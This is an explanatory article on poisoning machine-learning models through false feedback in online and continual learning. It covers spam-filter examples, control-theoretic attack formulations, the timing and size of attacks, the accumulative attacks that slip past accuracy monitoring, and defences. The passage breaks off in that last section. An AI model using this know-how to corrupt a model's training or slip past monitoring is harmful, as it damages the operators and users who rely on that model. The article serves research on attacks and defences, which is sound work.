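# Manipulation of feedback in online and continual learning: when attacks are timed, how large they must be, and what limits them

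## How models learn from a stream of feedback, and who can tamper with it

Feedback poisoning means supplying false labels, ratings, preferences or rewards to a machine-learning model to change what it learns. It is a form of data poisoning, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. According to NIST, the first poisoning attacks were against software that generated signatures of computer worms (2006) and against spam filters (2008). Later research dealt mostly with attackers who corrupt a finished dataset before training begins. But many models keep learning after release from data the public supplies, so an attacker can also choose when to act.

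Spam filters are an everyday example of models that learn from user feedback. Users mark unwanted messages in their inbox as spam and wanted messages in their spam folder as "not spam". Gmail's filters learn from both actions, alongside other signals such as the sender's network address (Kumaran, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, 2022). Spammers can open accounts and submit the same kinds of feedback. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported from Google's anti-abuse work that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018.

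The filter and its users form a loop. The filter sorts a message, and a user's report then serves as the label, meaning the answer the filter should have given. The learning procedure adjusts the filter's internal numbers to bring its answer to that message closer to the label, and the adjusted filter then sorts the next user's mail. Other systems, including language models trained on their users' ratings, run the same loop on other kinds of feedback. A rating is a score for an output, a preference is a choice of the better of two outputs, and a reward is a number that scores an action the model took.

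### One update

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the loop as a single equation:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), z(t))

Here θ(t) is the set of model parameters at step t, and these are the internal numbers that determine the model's answers. The learning rule is f, and z(t) is the example that has just arrived, usually a pair of an input x(t) and a label y(t). An outsider normally has no direct access to θ or f but can influence both through z.

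The commonest learning rule is gradient descent. It needs a loss, written ℓ, which measures how far the model's answer lies from the label. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule takes a step the opposite way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇ℓ(θ(t), z(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Google's introductory course page *Linear regression* compares training on a fixed dataset to a ball rolling down a hill and stopping at the bottom. On a stream, each new example slightly changes the shape of the hill, and an attacker can tilt it in a chosen direction by supplying a false label.

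A filter with a single parameter makes the arithmetic visible. Let θ be the filter's estimate of the probability that mail from one particular sender is spam. A report of spam has the label y = 1 and a report of "not spam" has the label y = 0. With the loss ½(θ − y)², the gradient is θ − y, and the update becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η (y(t) − θ(t)),

which moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the latest label. Start at θ = 0.8 with η = 0.1. An honest report of spam raises the estimate to 0.82, while a false report of "not spam" lowers it to 0.72. The lie has shifted the model by 0.10 compared with the truth.

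Most systems average the gradient over a batch of examples before changing any parameter, instead of taking a step for each example. If a batch holds nine honest reports of spam and one false one, the average label is 0.9 and the estimate moves from 0.8 to 0.81. Ten honest reports would have moved it to 0.82, so the false report shifts the estimate by 0.01. The attacker's influence on a step therefore depends on the poison share, the fraction of incoming feedback that the attacker controls.

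### Training once, continuously or in rounds

The simplest approach is to train a model once on a fixed dataset and serve it unchanged until someone replaces it. Such a model goes stale, and Google's *Production ML systems* describes one that predicts flower purchases from data collected in July and August, works for some months and then fails around Valentine's Day. A model trained once also doesn't learn from feedback after release, so an attacker has to corrupt the dataset before training.

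At the other extreme, an online learner updates its parameters each time a new example or small batch arrives. The one-parameter filter above is an online learner, so reports from both users and attackers take effect immediately.

Updating in periodic rounds falls between the two. The operator collects feedback for a while and then trains on it. In their 2008 work on the open-source spam filter SpamBayes, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed an organisation that retrains on everyone's received mail about once a week to keep up with changes in both spam and legitimate mail. If each round starts from scratch on all the stored data, a false report affects every round until someone deletes it or it becomes too old for the training set. If each round starts from the current parameters and uses only new data, the false report is used in one round, and afterwards only its effect on the parameters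 remains.

Continual fine-tuning repeatedly updates an already trained model on newly collected data, usually in rounds that start from the current parameters. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello et al., 2025) describes it as a stream of lightweight updates after deployment and notes that its cycles tend to be relatively infrequent. But updates are becoming more frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) reports that the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

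Some systems fall between online updates and training in rounds. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model serves requests while a separate process trains it. The system stores each interaction with its reward in a buffer, draws random batches for gradient steps, and discards each interaction after a set number of updates. With one of the training algorithms tested, performance improved as this limit was raised to 25 updates, but training became unstable beyond that. Operators thus have good reason to reuse feedback, and a false reward sent once could be used in several updates.

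### What an attacker can change, know and want

Attackers differ in which part of z(t) they can change. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that alter labels, attacks that alter inputs and leave the labels correct, and attacks that alter both or fabricate whole examples. With two classes, a label attack replaces y with 1 − y. With preferences, the equivalent attack marks the worse of two answers as the better one, and with rewards, it reports a different number. The spammers Bursztein described supply labels. The attacker in the SpamBayes study writes the body of an email but not its header, and cannot choose the label, because the organisation always trains on the message as spam.

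Attackers also differ in whether they can alter other people's feedback or only add their own. Zhang and colleagues study the stronger attacker, who may replace each example z(t) that the environment produces with another, a(t), before the learner receives it. Somebody inside the data pipeline could do this. An ordinary user can only add feedback, and has to compete with the honest feedback that continues to arrive.

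NIST distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge, but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between; the attacker might know the type of model but not its parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but analysts use them to test a system against the worst case.

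When a model learns from a stream, an attack also depends on what the attacker knows about future data. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the learning rule f, the starting parameters and every example so far, but not the future examples or the probability distribution that generates them. They contrast this with a clairvoyant attacker, who knows all future data. The clairvoyant case is useful even though it is unrealistic, because a real attacker with the same powers and aims cannot do better than the best clairvoyant one. Real attackers can sometimes predict part of the future data. Nelson and colleagues, for example, consider a contractor who expects a rival's bid to reach the victim's inbox and can guess many of the words in it.

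As to what attackers want, Zhang and colleagues express each goal as a cost that the attacker tries to keep low, a function of the current parameters:

- General damage: −‖θ − θ̂‖, which falls as the model moves away from a good model θ̂.
- A target model: ‖θ − θ†‖, which falls as the model approaches parameters θ† that the attacker has picked.
- One specific behaviour: ℓ(θ, z†), the loss on a chosen example z†, which falls as the model learns to give the attacker's answer there.

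The vocabulary in this area is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if it aims at a target model, whereas Zhao and colleagues and NIST use the word for attacks that cause errors on particular inputs while the model otherwise works normally. Zhao and colleagues and NIST also put backdoors in a separate category, for attacks in which a planted pattern in the input triggers the unwanted behaviour. In spam filtering, an attacker seeking general damage might cause the filter to misfile so many messages that users switch it off. An attacker seeking a specific behaviour might want the filter to let one sender's advertisements through or block a rival's bid.

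Attackers' goals also differ in when the model's state matters. An attacker with a running objective cares about the state at every step, like a spammer who sends mail every day. An attacker with a deadline objective cares only about the state at one final time, like a spammer preparing for a single large mailing.

Manipulation has a price as well. Zhang and colleagues combine it with the goal into a running cost for each step:

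g = λ · g_nef(θ(t)) + g_per(z(t), a(t))

Here g_nef is one of the goal functions above, and g_per penalizes the distance between the true example and its replacement, so changing a rating from two stars to three adds a smaller penalty than changing it to five. If the attacker can only flip two-valued labels, g_per counts the flips. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal relative to this penalty. An attacker with a small λ changes only the few examples where a change achieves a lot. In practice, an attacker also needs accounts and labour and risks exposure, and the distance between two examples captures none of these well. A researcher can instead set a hard limit, such as a maximum poison share, and ask how much harm an attacker can do within it.

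### Why the moment of an attack matters

Later updates partly overwrite earlier ones. In the one-parameter filter a false report in place of a true one shifts the estimate by η, and each further update multiplies the remaining shift by 1 − η. After k more updates the shift is

η (1 − η)^k.

With η = 0.1, the shift from a false report starts at 0.10 and falls to 0.035 after ten updates and 0.012 after twenty. With η = 0.01, it starts at 0.01 but takes about 69 updates to halve, so from the 25th update onwards it is larger than the shift with η = 0.1. A higher learning rate therefore makes the error larger at first but shorter-lived. In this filter the two effects cancel exactly, and the shift summed over all later steps is 1 whatever the learning rate. An attacker with a deadline objective gains most from a false report sent just before the deadline. For a running objective, an early report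 is worth more because its effect accumulates over more steps.

Neural networks have many parameters and do not forget so neatly. Bell and colleagues use the standard term catastrophic forgetting for the loss of earlier knowledge when a network learns something new. Fallah and colleagues measured a mild form of it by dividing 100 scenarios into five groups and training a language model on one group after another. By the end, its success rate on the earlier groups had dropped from its best level by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the training algorithm. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites evidence that low learning rates during fine-tuning partly reduce forgetting, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Some of what seems lost may also remain in the model. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a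 study by Kotha and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit guess about which task it faces rather than erasing its abilities. These findings concern skills that developers wanted to keep, so they do not settle how fast a deliberately planted behaviour fades.

An adaptive attacker observes how the model changes and chooses the next manipulation accordingly. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes poisoning a stream potentially more dangerous than poisoning a fixed dataset. Suppose the one-parameter filter blocks a sender whenever θ exceeds 0.5. Starting from θ = 0.8 with η = 0.1, five false "not spam" reports in a row lower the estimate to 0.47. If honest reports arrive in between, five may not be enough, and an attacker who fixed the number in advance may fail. An attacker who can check whether a message gets through can keep sending false reports until one does.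 The effect of each report also depends on the current estimate. A false "not spam" report lowers the estimate by 0.08 when it is 0.8, but by only 0.02 when it is 0.2.

A model's mistakes can also reduce the feedback that would correct them. Nelson and colleagues point out that typical users read most of their inbox and rarely open the spam folder. Users will therefore soon complain about spam that a filter lets through, but they may report few of the legitimate messages it hides, because they never see them.

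### Limits, noise and penalties

Four more terms describe conditions that affect how far false feedback moves a model. A rate limit caps how much feedback one source can contribute, or how much that feedback can count, in a given period, such as a maximum number of spam reports per account per day. Label noise means random errors in labels or preferences that no attacker chose, as when a user presses the wrong button. Added noise is randomness the defender deliberately puts into labels or updates. Regularisation is a penalty, usually an extra term in the loss, that keeps parameters small or close to their previous values. In continual learning, as Bell and colleagues explain, it is usually meant to protect the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. The penalty does not depend on whether feedback is true, so it can slow both the learning of a false report and the correction after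 the model has learned one.

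## 2018: Attacks planned over a known stream of data

In the first systematic study of poisoning an online learner, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) assumed a clairvoyant attacker, who knows the whole data stream in advance. This attacker also knows the learning algorithm and any defence, and may change at most K examples. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, point out that such foresight effectively turns the online problem into an offline one, since the attacker can work out the whole attack before the first example arrives.

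The learner in the 2018 study is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and assigns the input to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. After each example it takes one gradient step on the logistic loss, which is close to zero when the classifier is right by a wide margin and grows as it becomes more wrong. The learner uses regularisation and restricts every feature to the range from −1 to 1, because otherwise a single example with huge feature values could move the weights almost anywhere.

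Wang and Chaudhuri separated two attacker goals. In their "semi-online" setting, the attacker has a deadline objective and wants the final classifier to make as many errors as possible, regardless of how earlier classifiers perform. This fits an operator who trains on a stream and then deploys the final classifier. In their "fully-online" setting, the attacker has a running objective and wants a high total error over all the classifiers produced along the way. This fits a system in constant use, such as one that predicts share prices.

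### Searching for the best changes

A model trained on a fixed dataset ends up at the parameters that minimise the loss on that dataset, and earlier attack methods relied on this. On a stream, the final parameters depend on the order of the examples, and changing one example alters every later model. The attacker must also choose which examples to change. There are more than 10^55 ways to pick 40 examples out of 400, which is too many to try.

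Wang and Chaudhuri first changed the attacker's goal from error rate to the logistic loss on 200 separate examples, because an error rate moves in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. Simply maximising this loss can get stuck at a classifier that gives every input the same answer, so they reversed the labels of the 200 examples and had the attacker push the learner towards fitting the reversed labels.

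Wang and Chaudhuri next worked out how much each example affects the final classifier. By the chain rule of calculus, this effect is a product, with one factor for the example's own update and one for each later update, like the η(1 − η)^k of the one-parameter spam filter. They computed the products for all positions in a single sweep from the end of the stream to the beginning.

They then compared three ways of choosing positions:

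- In the incremental attack, the attacker finds the example where a change would help most, alters it slightly, recalculates and repeats, until K examples have changed or further steps bring no gain.
- In the interval attack, the attacker considers blocks of K consecutive examples, optimises the changes within each block and keeps the best block.
- In the teach-and-reinforce attack, the attacker spends a fraction α of the K changes on the very first examples and spaces the others evenly over the rest of the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri tried α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

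They call the incremental attack greedy because it improves one example at a time. It still takes the whole future stream into account, whereas "greedy" usually describes an attack that looks at most one update ahead.

### Where the changes fell

The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four classification tasks: separating two clouds of synthetic points, handwritten 1s from 7s, pictures of sandals from boots, and spam from legitimate email. Without an attack, the learner classified more than 90% of test examples correctly on every task. Wang and Chaudhuri compared their attackers with two simpler ones. One used a method designed for fixed datasets and placed its examples at random positions in the stream. The other flipped labels at the start, at the end or at random, and Wang and Chaudhuri counted whichever worked best. Neither did as well as the best of the new attacks. The new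 attacks were highly effective on every task except the synthetic one.

The new attacks rewrite the inputs, which someone who only supplies ratings or spam reports cannot do. The label-flipping attacker is the closer model of feedback poisoning, so the main results overstate what such a person could achieve. The budgets were also generous. When Wang and Chaudhuri recorded which positions the interval attack chose, they let it change up to 10% of the stream for the image tasks, 20% for email and 40% for the synthetic points.

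The positions depended on the goal and on how the learning rate changed over time:

| Learning rate at step t | Deadline objective | Running objective |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start; more spread out for the incremental attack on images |
| Slow decay, in proportion to 1/√t | End of the stream | Start; more spread out for the incremental attack on images |
| Fast decay, in proportion to 1/t | Start | Start |

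The incremental and interval attacks worked best for the deadline objective, and teach-and-reinforce worked best for the running one. The teach-and-reinforce attack cannot concentrate its changes at the end of the stream. Its best setting for a deadline with a constant or slowly decaying learning rate was usually α = 0, which spreads the changes evenly.

When the learning rate decays quickly, even a deadline attack moves to the start of the stream. The one-parameter filter shows how this can happen. Suppose its learning rate at step t is 0.25/t, the schedule used for the image tasks. Later updates are then so small that they barely overwrite earlier ones, and a false report at the tenth step moves the final estimate about 5.7 times as much as one at the hundredth. With a learning rate of 1/t, the estimate is the plain average of all the reports, so their order makes no difference.

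Attacks did the most damage under fast decay, and the deadline setting appeared easier to attack than the running setting. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that in both cases the outcome depends heavily on a few examples. They recommend methods that avoid this dependence, such as averaging the models from the second half of the stream so far, but they did not test that defence.

In a follow-up, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied learners that discard suspicious examples. The attacker adds examples instead of altering existing ones. A filter that only rejects very large inputs is weak, because the attacker can append examples to the end of the stream, each pointing from the current model towards the target. Halving the remaining distance takes at most a roughly fixed number of these examples. If a trusted annotator supplies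 the labels, then under some conditions no number of added examples can reach the target. Wang and colleagues judged that the most promising filter may be one that measures how far an input lies from the centre of its class, along the line joining the centres of the two classes. This filter needs some clean data to start with.

This work all concerns linear classifiers and short streams. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues still list gradual poisoning of a model over many learning cycles as a subject for future research.

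### The attack as a control problem

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest cost. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposed it as a foundation for the study of attacks on learning systems. For an attack on an online learner, the parts are as follows:

- The state is whatever the controller wants to steer, in this case the model's parameters θ(t).
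- The action a(t) is the training example the attacker sends at step t.
- The dynamics are the rule that turns one state and action into the next state, so here they are the learning rule f.
- The running cost g is the cost per step introduced earlier. For an attacker in a hurry, it can simply equal 1 at every step.
- The terminal cost Φ depends only on the final state, for example on its distance from a target model.
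- The horizon T is the number of steps, which may be infinite.

The harm goes into the terminal cost for a deadline objective and into the running cost for a running objective. Zhu notes that poisoning a fixed dataset is a control problem with only one step, so the attacker has no choice of timing.

If the attacker knows the stream, nothing in the problem is random, and the method of Lagrange multipliers applies. The attacker wants the lowest total cost, but the states must obey the learning rule. The method adds each step of the rule to the total, multiplied by an unknown number p:

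L = Φ(θ(T)) + Σ [ g(θ(t), a(t)) + p(t+1) · ( f(θ(t), a(t)) − θ(t+1) ) ]

The sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1, and the known examples are part of f. At the best attack, a tiny change to any state or action leaves L unchanged. For a model with one parameter, setting the corresponding derivatives to zero gives

p(t) = ∂g/∂θ(t) + p(t+1) · ∂f/∂θ(t), with p(T) = ∂Φ/∂θ(T)

∂g/∂a(t) + p(t+1) · ∂f/∂a(t) = 0

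The co-state p(t) measures how much the total cost would rise if the parameter were slightly higher at step t. The state runs forwards from its starting value, while the co-state runs backwards from the end (Stanford lecture slides, *LQR via Lagrange multipliers*, 2009). The backward sweep in Wang and Chaudhuri's method calculates the same kind of quantity. The last equation balances the cost of a slightly stronger action now against the later cost it avoids.

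These conditions identify the best attack when the learner is linear and the costs are quadratic. In other cases, several attacks may satisfy them, and the attacker has to compare their costs. The alternative is dynamic programming. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) describes this as working backwards from the final step to find the best action in every possible state, which produces a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. A fixed list of actions is enough when the stream is known, but an attacker who cannot see future data benefits from a policy. Zhang and colleagues studied that case in 2019.

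Zhu acknowledges that writing an attack as a control problem does not make it easy to solve, because the learning rules of real systems are complicated and attackers often don't know them. Zhu also notes that the framework assumes costs add up over the steps and mostly leaves out defenders who respond to the attack. Zhu suggests reducing outsiders' control over the learner as one general defence.

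### Teaching a model with as few examples as possible

Sequential machine teaching is the problem of finding the shortest series of training examples that takes a learner from its current parameters to chosen ones. The mathematics is the same whether a teacher uses the answer to speed up learning or an attacker uses it to install a harmful model. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) treats this as a control problem in which the learner must reach the target exactly, in as few steps as possible.

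Their learner fits a linear function by gradient descent on the squared error. The teacher chooses both the input and the label at each step, within limits on their size. They compared the optimal sequence with a greedy one, in which the teacher picks the example that brings the parameters closest to the target after the next update. On three tasks with a learning rate of 0.01, the optimal sequences took 151, 153 and 259 steps, against 219, 241 and 310 for the greedy ones. The gap widened when the start and the target were further apart. In the most extreme case, the optimal sequence took 346 steps and the greedy one 10,581.

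The greedy teacher does worse than the optimal one because its first steps quickly bring the parameters closer to the target, but into a region where no permitted example can move them far in the direction still needed. The optimal route avoids this region by taking what looks like a detour. It also uses inputs of the maximum permitted size throughout, while the greedy teacher's steps shrink as the parameters near the target.

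Finding the optimal attack took considerable computation even for this simple learner. For one task with a learning rate of 0.001, the optimal sequence had 2,570 steps and took about five minutes to compute on a laptop, although treating time as continuous cut this to a few seconds. Lessard and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that, in the continuous version, some optimal path always lies in a two-dimensional plane, however many parameters the learner has. They also warn that when a precomputed sequence is used in practice, small numerical errors accumulate and the learner drifts from the planned path.

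*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) applies a similar reduction to simple neural networks. It describes online gradient descent in very large models with a few summary quantities and applies optimal control to them. It uses this method to find training schedules that make a model learn well, not to attack it.

### A worked example: one learner, two goals

The following calculation is an original illustration and not a published result. Let d(t) be the learner's position on a line from the truth, at 0, to the attacker's target, at 1. The attacker's action a(t) is the strength of the false feedback at each step, where 0 means honest feedback and 1 means feedback that fully supports the target. With learning rate h, the update is

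d(t+1) = (1 − h) d(t) + h a(t)

This example uses the same one-parameter filter, with the label replaced by a(t). Here h = 0.02 and d(0) = 0. Each action carries a penalty of a(t)², so one large action is penalized more than several small ones with the same total.

**With a deadline objective**, only the final position d(T) matters, and the running cost is just a(t)². The two conditions from the Lagrangian become

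p(t) = (1 − h) p(t+1)

a(t) = −(h/2) p(t+1)

The co-state is negative, because moving towards the target lowers the attacker's cost. Going back one step from the end multiplies it by 1 − h, and the best action shrinks with it:

a(t) = a(T−1) · (1 − h)^(T−1−t)

The exponent is the number of updates that follow the action. A push 50 steps before the last should therefore be 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36 times as strong as the final one, and a push 100 steps before it 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13 times.

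Suppose the attacker has 200 steps and must have the learner at the halfway point, d = 0.5, at the end. The final action is then 0.99, and the squared actions sum to about 24.8. Sending the same actions in reverse order, strongest first, would leave the learner at only 0.07.

The averaging defence that Wang and Chaudhuri suggest would weaken such a late attack. If the operator uses the average of the last 200 models in a long stream, the best time for a single false report moves back to the start of that window, and its effect falls from 0.02 to about 0.005. Averaging offers no such protection against an attacker who pushes the model steadily throughout the stream, because the average eventually moves as far as the model does.

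**With a running objective**, let the attacker pay (1 − d(t))² + a(t)² at every step, with no discount for later steps and no end in sight. The first term now enters the co-state equation, and eliminating p leaves

a(t−1) = (1 − h) a(t) + h (1 − d(t))

Once the learner has settled, a and d are constant, so the update gives d = a. The equation above gives a = 1 − d, so both equal 0.5. This agrees with a result of Margiotta and colleagues for a linear learner with very large batches when they weight the two costs equally.

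If the action on the way to that level exceeds 0.5 by a fixed multiple of the learner's remaining distance from 0.5, the two equations give 0.408 for that multiple. The learner starts 0.5 below its resting level, so the first action is 0.5 + 0.408 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70. The excess over 0.5 then halves about every 24 steps.

| Update | Best action, deadline after 200 updates | Best action, running objective |
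|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 150 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

If the attack with the running objective had a known end, the action would shrink as the end approached and reach zero at the last step, where manipulation can no longer affect any state that counts towards the objective. Good timing matters much less here than under a deadline. An attacker who used a constant 0.5 from the start would do only about 1.06 worse in total, roughly what two steps at the resting level add to the objective.

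Both profiles are smooth because the cost is quadratic. An attacker who can only lie fully or not at all, as with a spam report, would meet the same deadline by making the last 35 reports false. An attacker with a running objective, a fixed number of lies and a known end would do best to lie at the start. Wang and Chaudhuri's interval attack favoured the same positions when the learning rate was constant or decayed slowly. For such learners, the best time to attack depends on the attacker's goal, but if the learning rate falls quickly enough, the start is best for both goals.

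## 2019 to 2021: Attacks planned without knowing future data

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who cannot see future data or change earlier examples, and asked how closely such an attacker could match a clairvoyant one. They assumed that examples are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution P, which the attacker can only estimate from the examples so far.

### The attack as a Markov decision process

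A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, the decision-maker observes a state, picks an action and pays a cost. The next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. For an attack on an online learner, the parts are as follows:

- The state is the pair (θ(t), z(t)), meaning the current model and the example that has just arrived. The example belongs in the state because the attacker sees it before acting, and because the penalty for a change depends on it.
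- The action a(t) is the example the attacker passes on to the learner. Choosing a(t) = z(t) leaves the data alone.
- In the transition, the model becomes f(θ(t), a(t)), and the environment draws the next example from P.
- The cost is the running cost g introduced earlier, a weighted sum of the model's distance from the attacker's goal and the size of the change to the example.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later costs. A cost k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which halves the weight about every 69 steps.

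The attacker looks for a policy that minimises the expected discounted total of these costs. The lowest total achievable from a given state, written V, satisfies

V(θ, z) = min over a of [ g(θ, z, a) + γ · E V(f(θ, a), z′) ]

where E is the average over the next example z′, drawn from P. The first term is the immediate cost, and the second covers everything that follows from the updated model.

In this equation, the next example doesn't depend on the model, but real feedback often does. For example, users may fail to report legitimate messages because the filter has hidden them.

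Defenders can use the same formulation. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar decision process and derives an upper bound on the harm an adaptive attacker can cause by supplying only a fixed fraction of the examples.

### Planning, acting once and planning again

An attacker who doesn't know P cannot calculate the average in the equation. Zhang and colleagues borrowed a solution from engineering called model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead but carries out only the first action of each plan. Their version works like this:

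1. The attacker estimates P by treating every example seen so far as equally likely to come up again.
2. The attacker draws an imagined future from this estimate, long enough for a plan of h steps.
3. A numerical solver searches for the series of h altered examples with the lowest discounted cost on that future. It uses the known learning rule f to work out each resulting model.
4. The attacker sends the learner only the first altered example in the series.
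5. When the next real example arrives, the attacker adds it to the estimate and makes a new plan.

To simplify planning, the method ignores all costs after step h and plans for one imagined future instead of averaging over many. Replanning limits the harm from a wrong guess about the future, because the attacker never carries out the later part of a plan.

A small calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why the horizon h matters. Suppose a learner moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each example. Every honest example equals 1, but the attacker wants the estimate to be 3. At each step the attacker pays the squared change to the example plus ten times the squared distance between the updated estimate and 3. With γ = 0.99, the estimate eventually settles at a level that depends on h:

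| Planning horizon | Level at which the estimate settles | Cost per step at that level |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 40.0 |
| 1 step | 1.18 | 33.1 |
| 20 steps | 2.27 | 7.0 |
| 80 steps | 2.64 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.67 | 3.9 |

Changing an example by 1 moves the estimate by only 0.01, so an attacker who counts only the effect on the next model sees almost no benefit from a large change. But the shift lasts for many steps, and an attacker who plans further ahead counts more of them. Planning beyond about 80 steps adds little, because by then discounting and later updates have removed most of the shift's value.

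### Learning a policy in advance

Planning requires a new search at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested an alternative, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method that learns a policy through trial and error. DDPG trains two neural networks. The "actor" takes the current model and the incoming example and outputs an altered example. The "critic" estimates the long-run result of taking an action in a given state. As these estimates improve, training adjusts the actor towards actions with better estimated results.

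Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in a simulation built from 1,000 examples recorded before the attack, then used it without retraining, so each decision needs only a quick calculation by the actor. They recommend planning when the problem is of moderate size and the learner updates about once a day, and the learned policy when the problem is larger and updates are frequent.

To run the simulation, the attacker must know the learning rule. Zhu had suggested in 2018 that reinforcement learning could also work for attackers who don't know the rule but can probe the system. The 2019 experiments did not test this.

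### The cost of not knowing the distribution

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by working from an estimate of P. Let ε be the difference between the estimated and true probabilities, added up over all possible examples, and let C be the highest possible cost of a single step. An attacker who uses the best policy for the estimated distribution then pays at most

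γ C ε / (1 − γ)²

more in expected total cost than one who uses the best policy for the true distribution. If the stream contains only N distinct examples and the attacker has seen n draws from it, then with probability at least 1 − δ the extra cost is at most

2γC / (1 − γ)² · √( ln(2^(N+1) / δ) / (2n) )

This bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so it halves when the number of examples quadruples. The estimate generally improves more slowly when examples take continuous values, especially if each example has many features.

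The theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution P. It also assumes that the examples and parameters stay within a bounded range, that the cost varies continuously, and that the attacker knows the learning rule and the current model. The attacker must also find the exact best policy for the estimated distribution, which neither planning over h steps nor DDPG guarantees. The theorem compares this attacker with one who knows P, not with a clairvoyant one who knows the future examples.

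With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is too loose to explain the experiments. The total cost of any policy is at most C/(1 − γ), or 100C, while the theorem multiplies Cε by 9,900, so the bound gives no information unless ε is below about 0.01. For a stream with 1,000 distinct examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an ε that small only after about 14 million observations. The attackers in the experiments had 1,000 observations before they started, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their success.

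### Tests on synthetic and real data

The synthetic test used soft k-means clustering, which summarises data by a few centres. Each new point pulls the centres towards it, and nearer centres move more. The points came from two overlapping groups centred on −1 and +1, and the learner's centres started at −2 and +2. The attacker wanted them at −3 and +3, so the centres had to move away from the true values. Zhang and colleagues ran every attack on the same stream of 500 points:

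| Attack | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3643 |
| Greedy | 3372 |
| Planned, with replanning | 1265 |
| Learned policy (DDPG) | 1267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 |

The planned attack and the learned policy both came within 1% of the clairvoyant attack's cost. The greedy attack achieved only about 11% of the clairvoyant attack's saving. It altered every point slightly and never brought the centres close to their targets. The planned attack and the learned policy made large changes early, at a high immediate cost, and then held the centres near the targets with smaller changes. This matches the earlier worked example of a running objective, in which the attacker pushes hardest at the start. Discounting adds to the effect here, because about half the total weight falls on the first 69 steps.

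The real-data tests used streams of 300 examples. The attacker faced a linear classifier trained by online logistic regression in five tests and a clustering learner in five others. The datasets included measurements of banknotes, breast cancer records, sonar signals and handwritten digits. The attacker tried to move the learner toward a randomly drawn model.

The planned attack matched the clairvoyant one in all seven tests that used a horizon of 80 steps. In the other three tests, all on the classifier, planning was slower, so Zhang and colleagues cut the horizon to 20 steps to keep the total planning time within the time DDPG took to train. The planned attack did worse in these three tests, and the learned policy beat it. The learned policy came close to the clairvoyant result in most of the ten tests.

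The greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack in all ten tests, but this result depends on how the greedy attacker weighs the future. Margiotta and colleagues later found that a greedy attack can match a clairvoyant one if the attacker calibrates the weight given to the model after the next update. In the small calculation above, raising that weight about fiftyfold would make the one-step attacker do as well as one that plans without limit.

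These tests are less direct evidence about false feedback, because the attacker in the classifier tests altered the inputs but not the labels, and clustering uses no labels. The attacker could also change every example by any amount, limited only by the penalty. The reported results combine the size of the changes with the distance from a random target, so they don't show how many mistakes the learner would make or whether an attacker could teach it a specific, useful behaviour.

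### Accumulative poisoning

Operators often monitor a model's accuracy and stop training if it falls, so an attack that lowers accuracy a little with each update gives them time to react. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to avoid giving this warning. The attacker prepares the model with a series of altered batches while accuracy stays within a normal range, then causes a sudden drop with one "trigger" batch. This is a deadline objective, since only the damage after the trigger counts.

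The method relies on how one update changes the model's loss on a separate set of validation examples. For a small step, the new loss is approximately

L(θ(T+1)) ≈ L(θ(T)) − η v·u

Here v is the gradient of the loss on the validation examples, u is the gradient on the arriving batch, and η is the learning rate. The product v·u is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This is normally true of a well-trained model, so learning from a clean batch also improves its answers to other examples.

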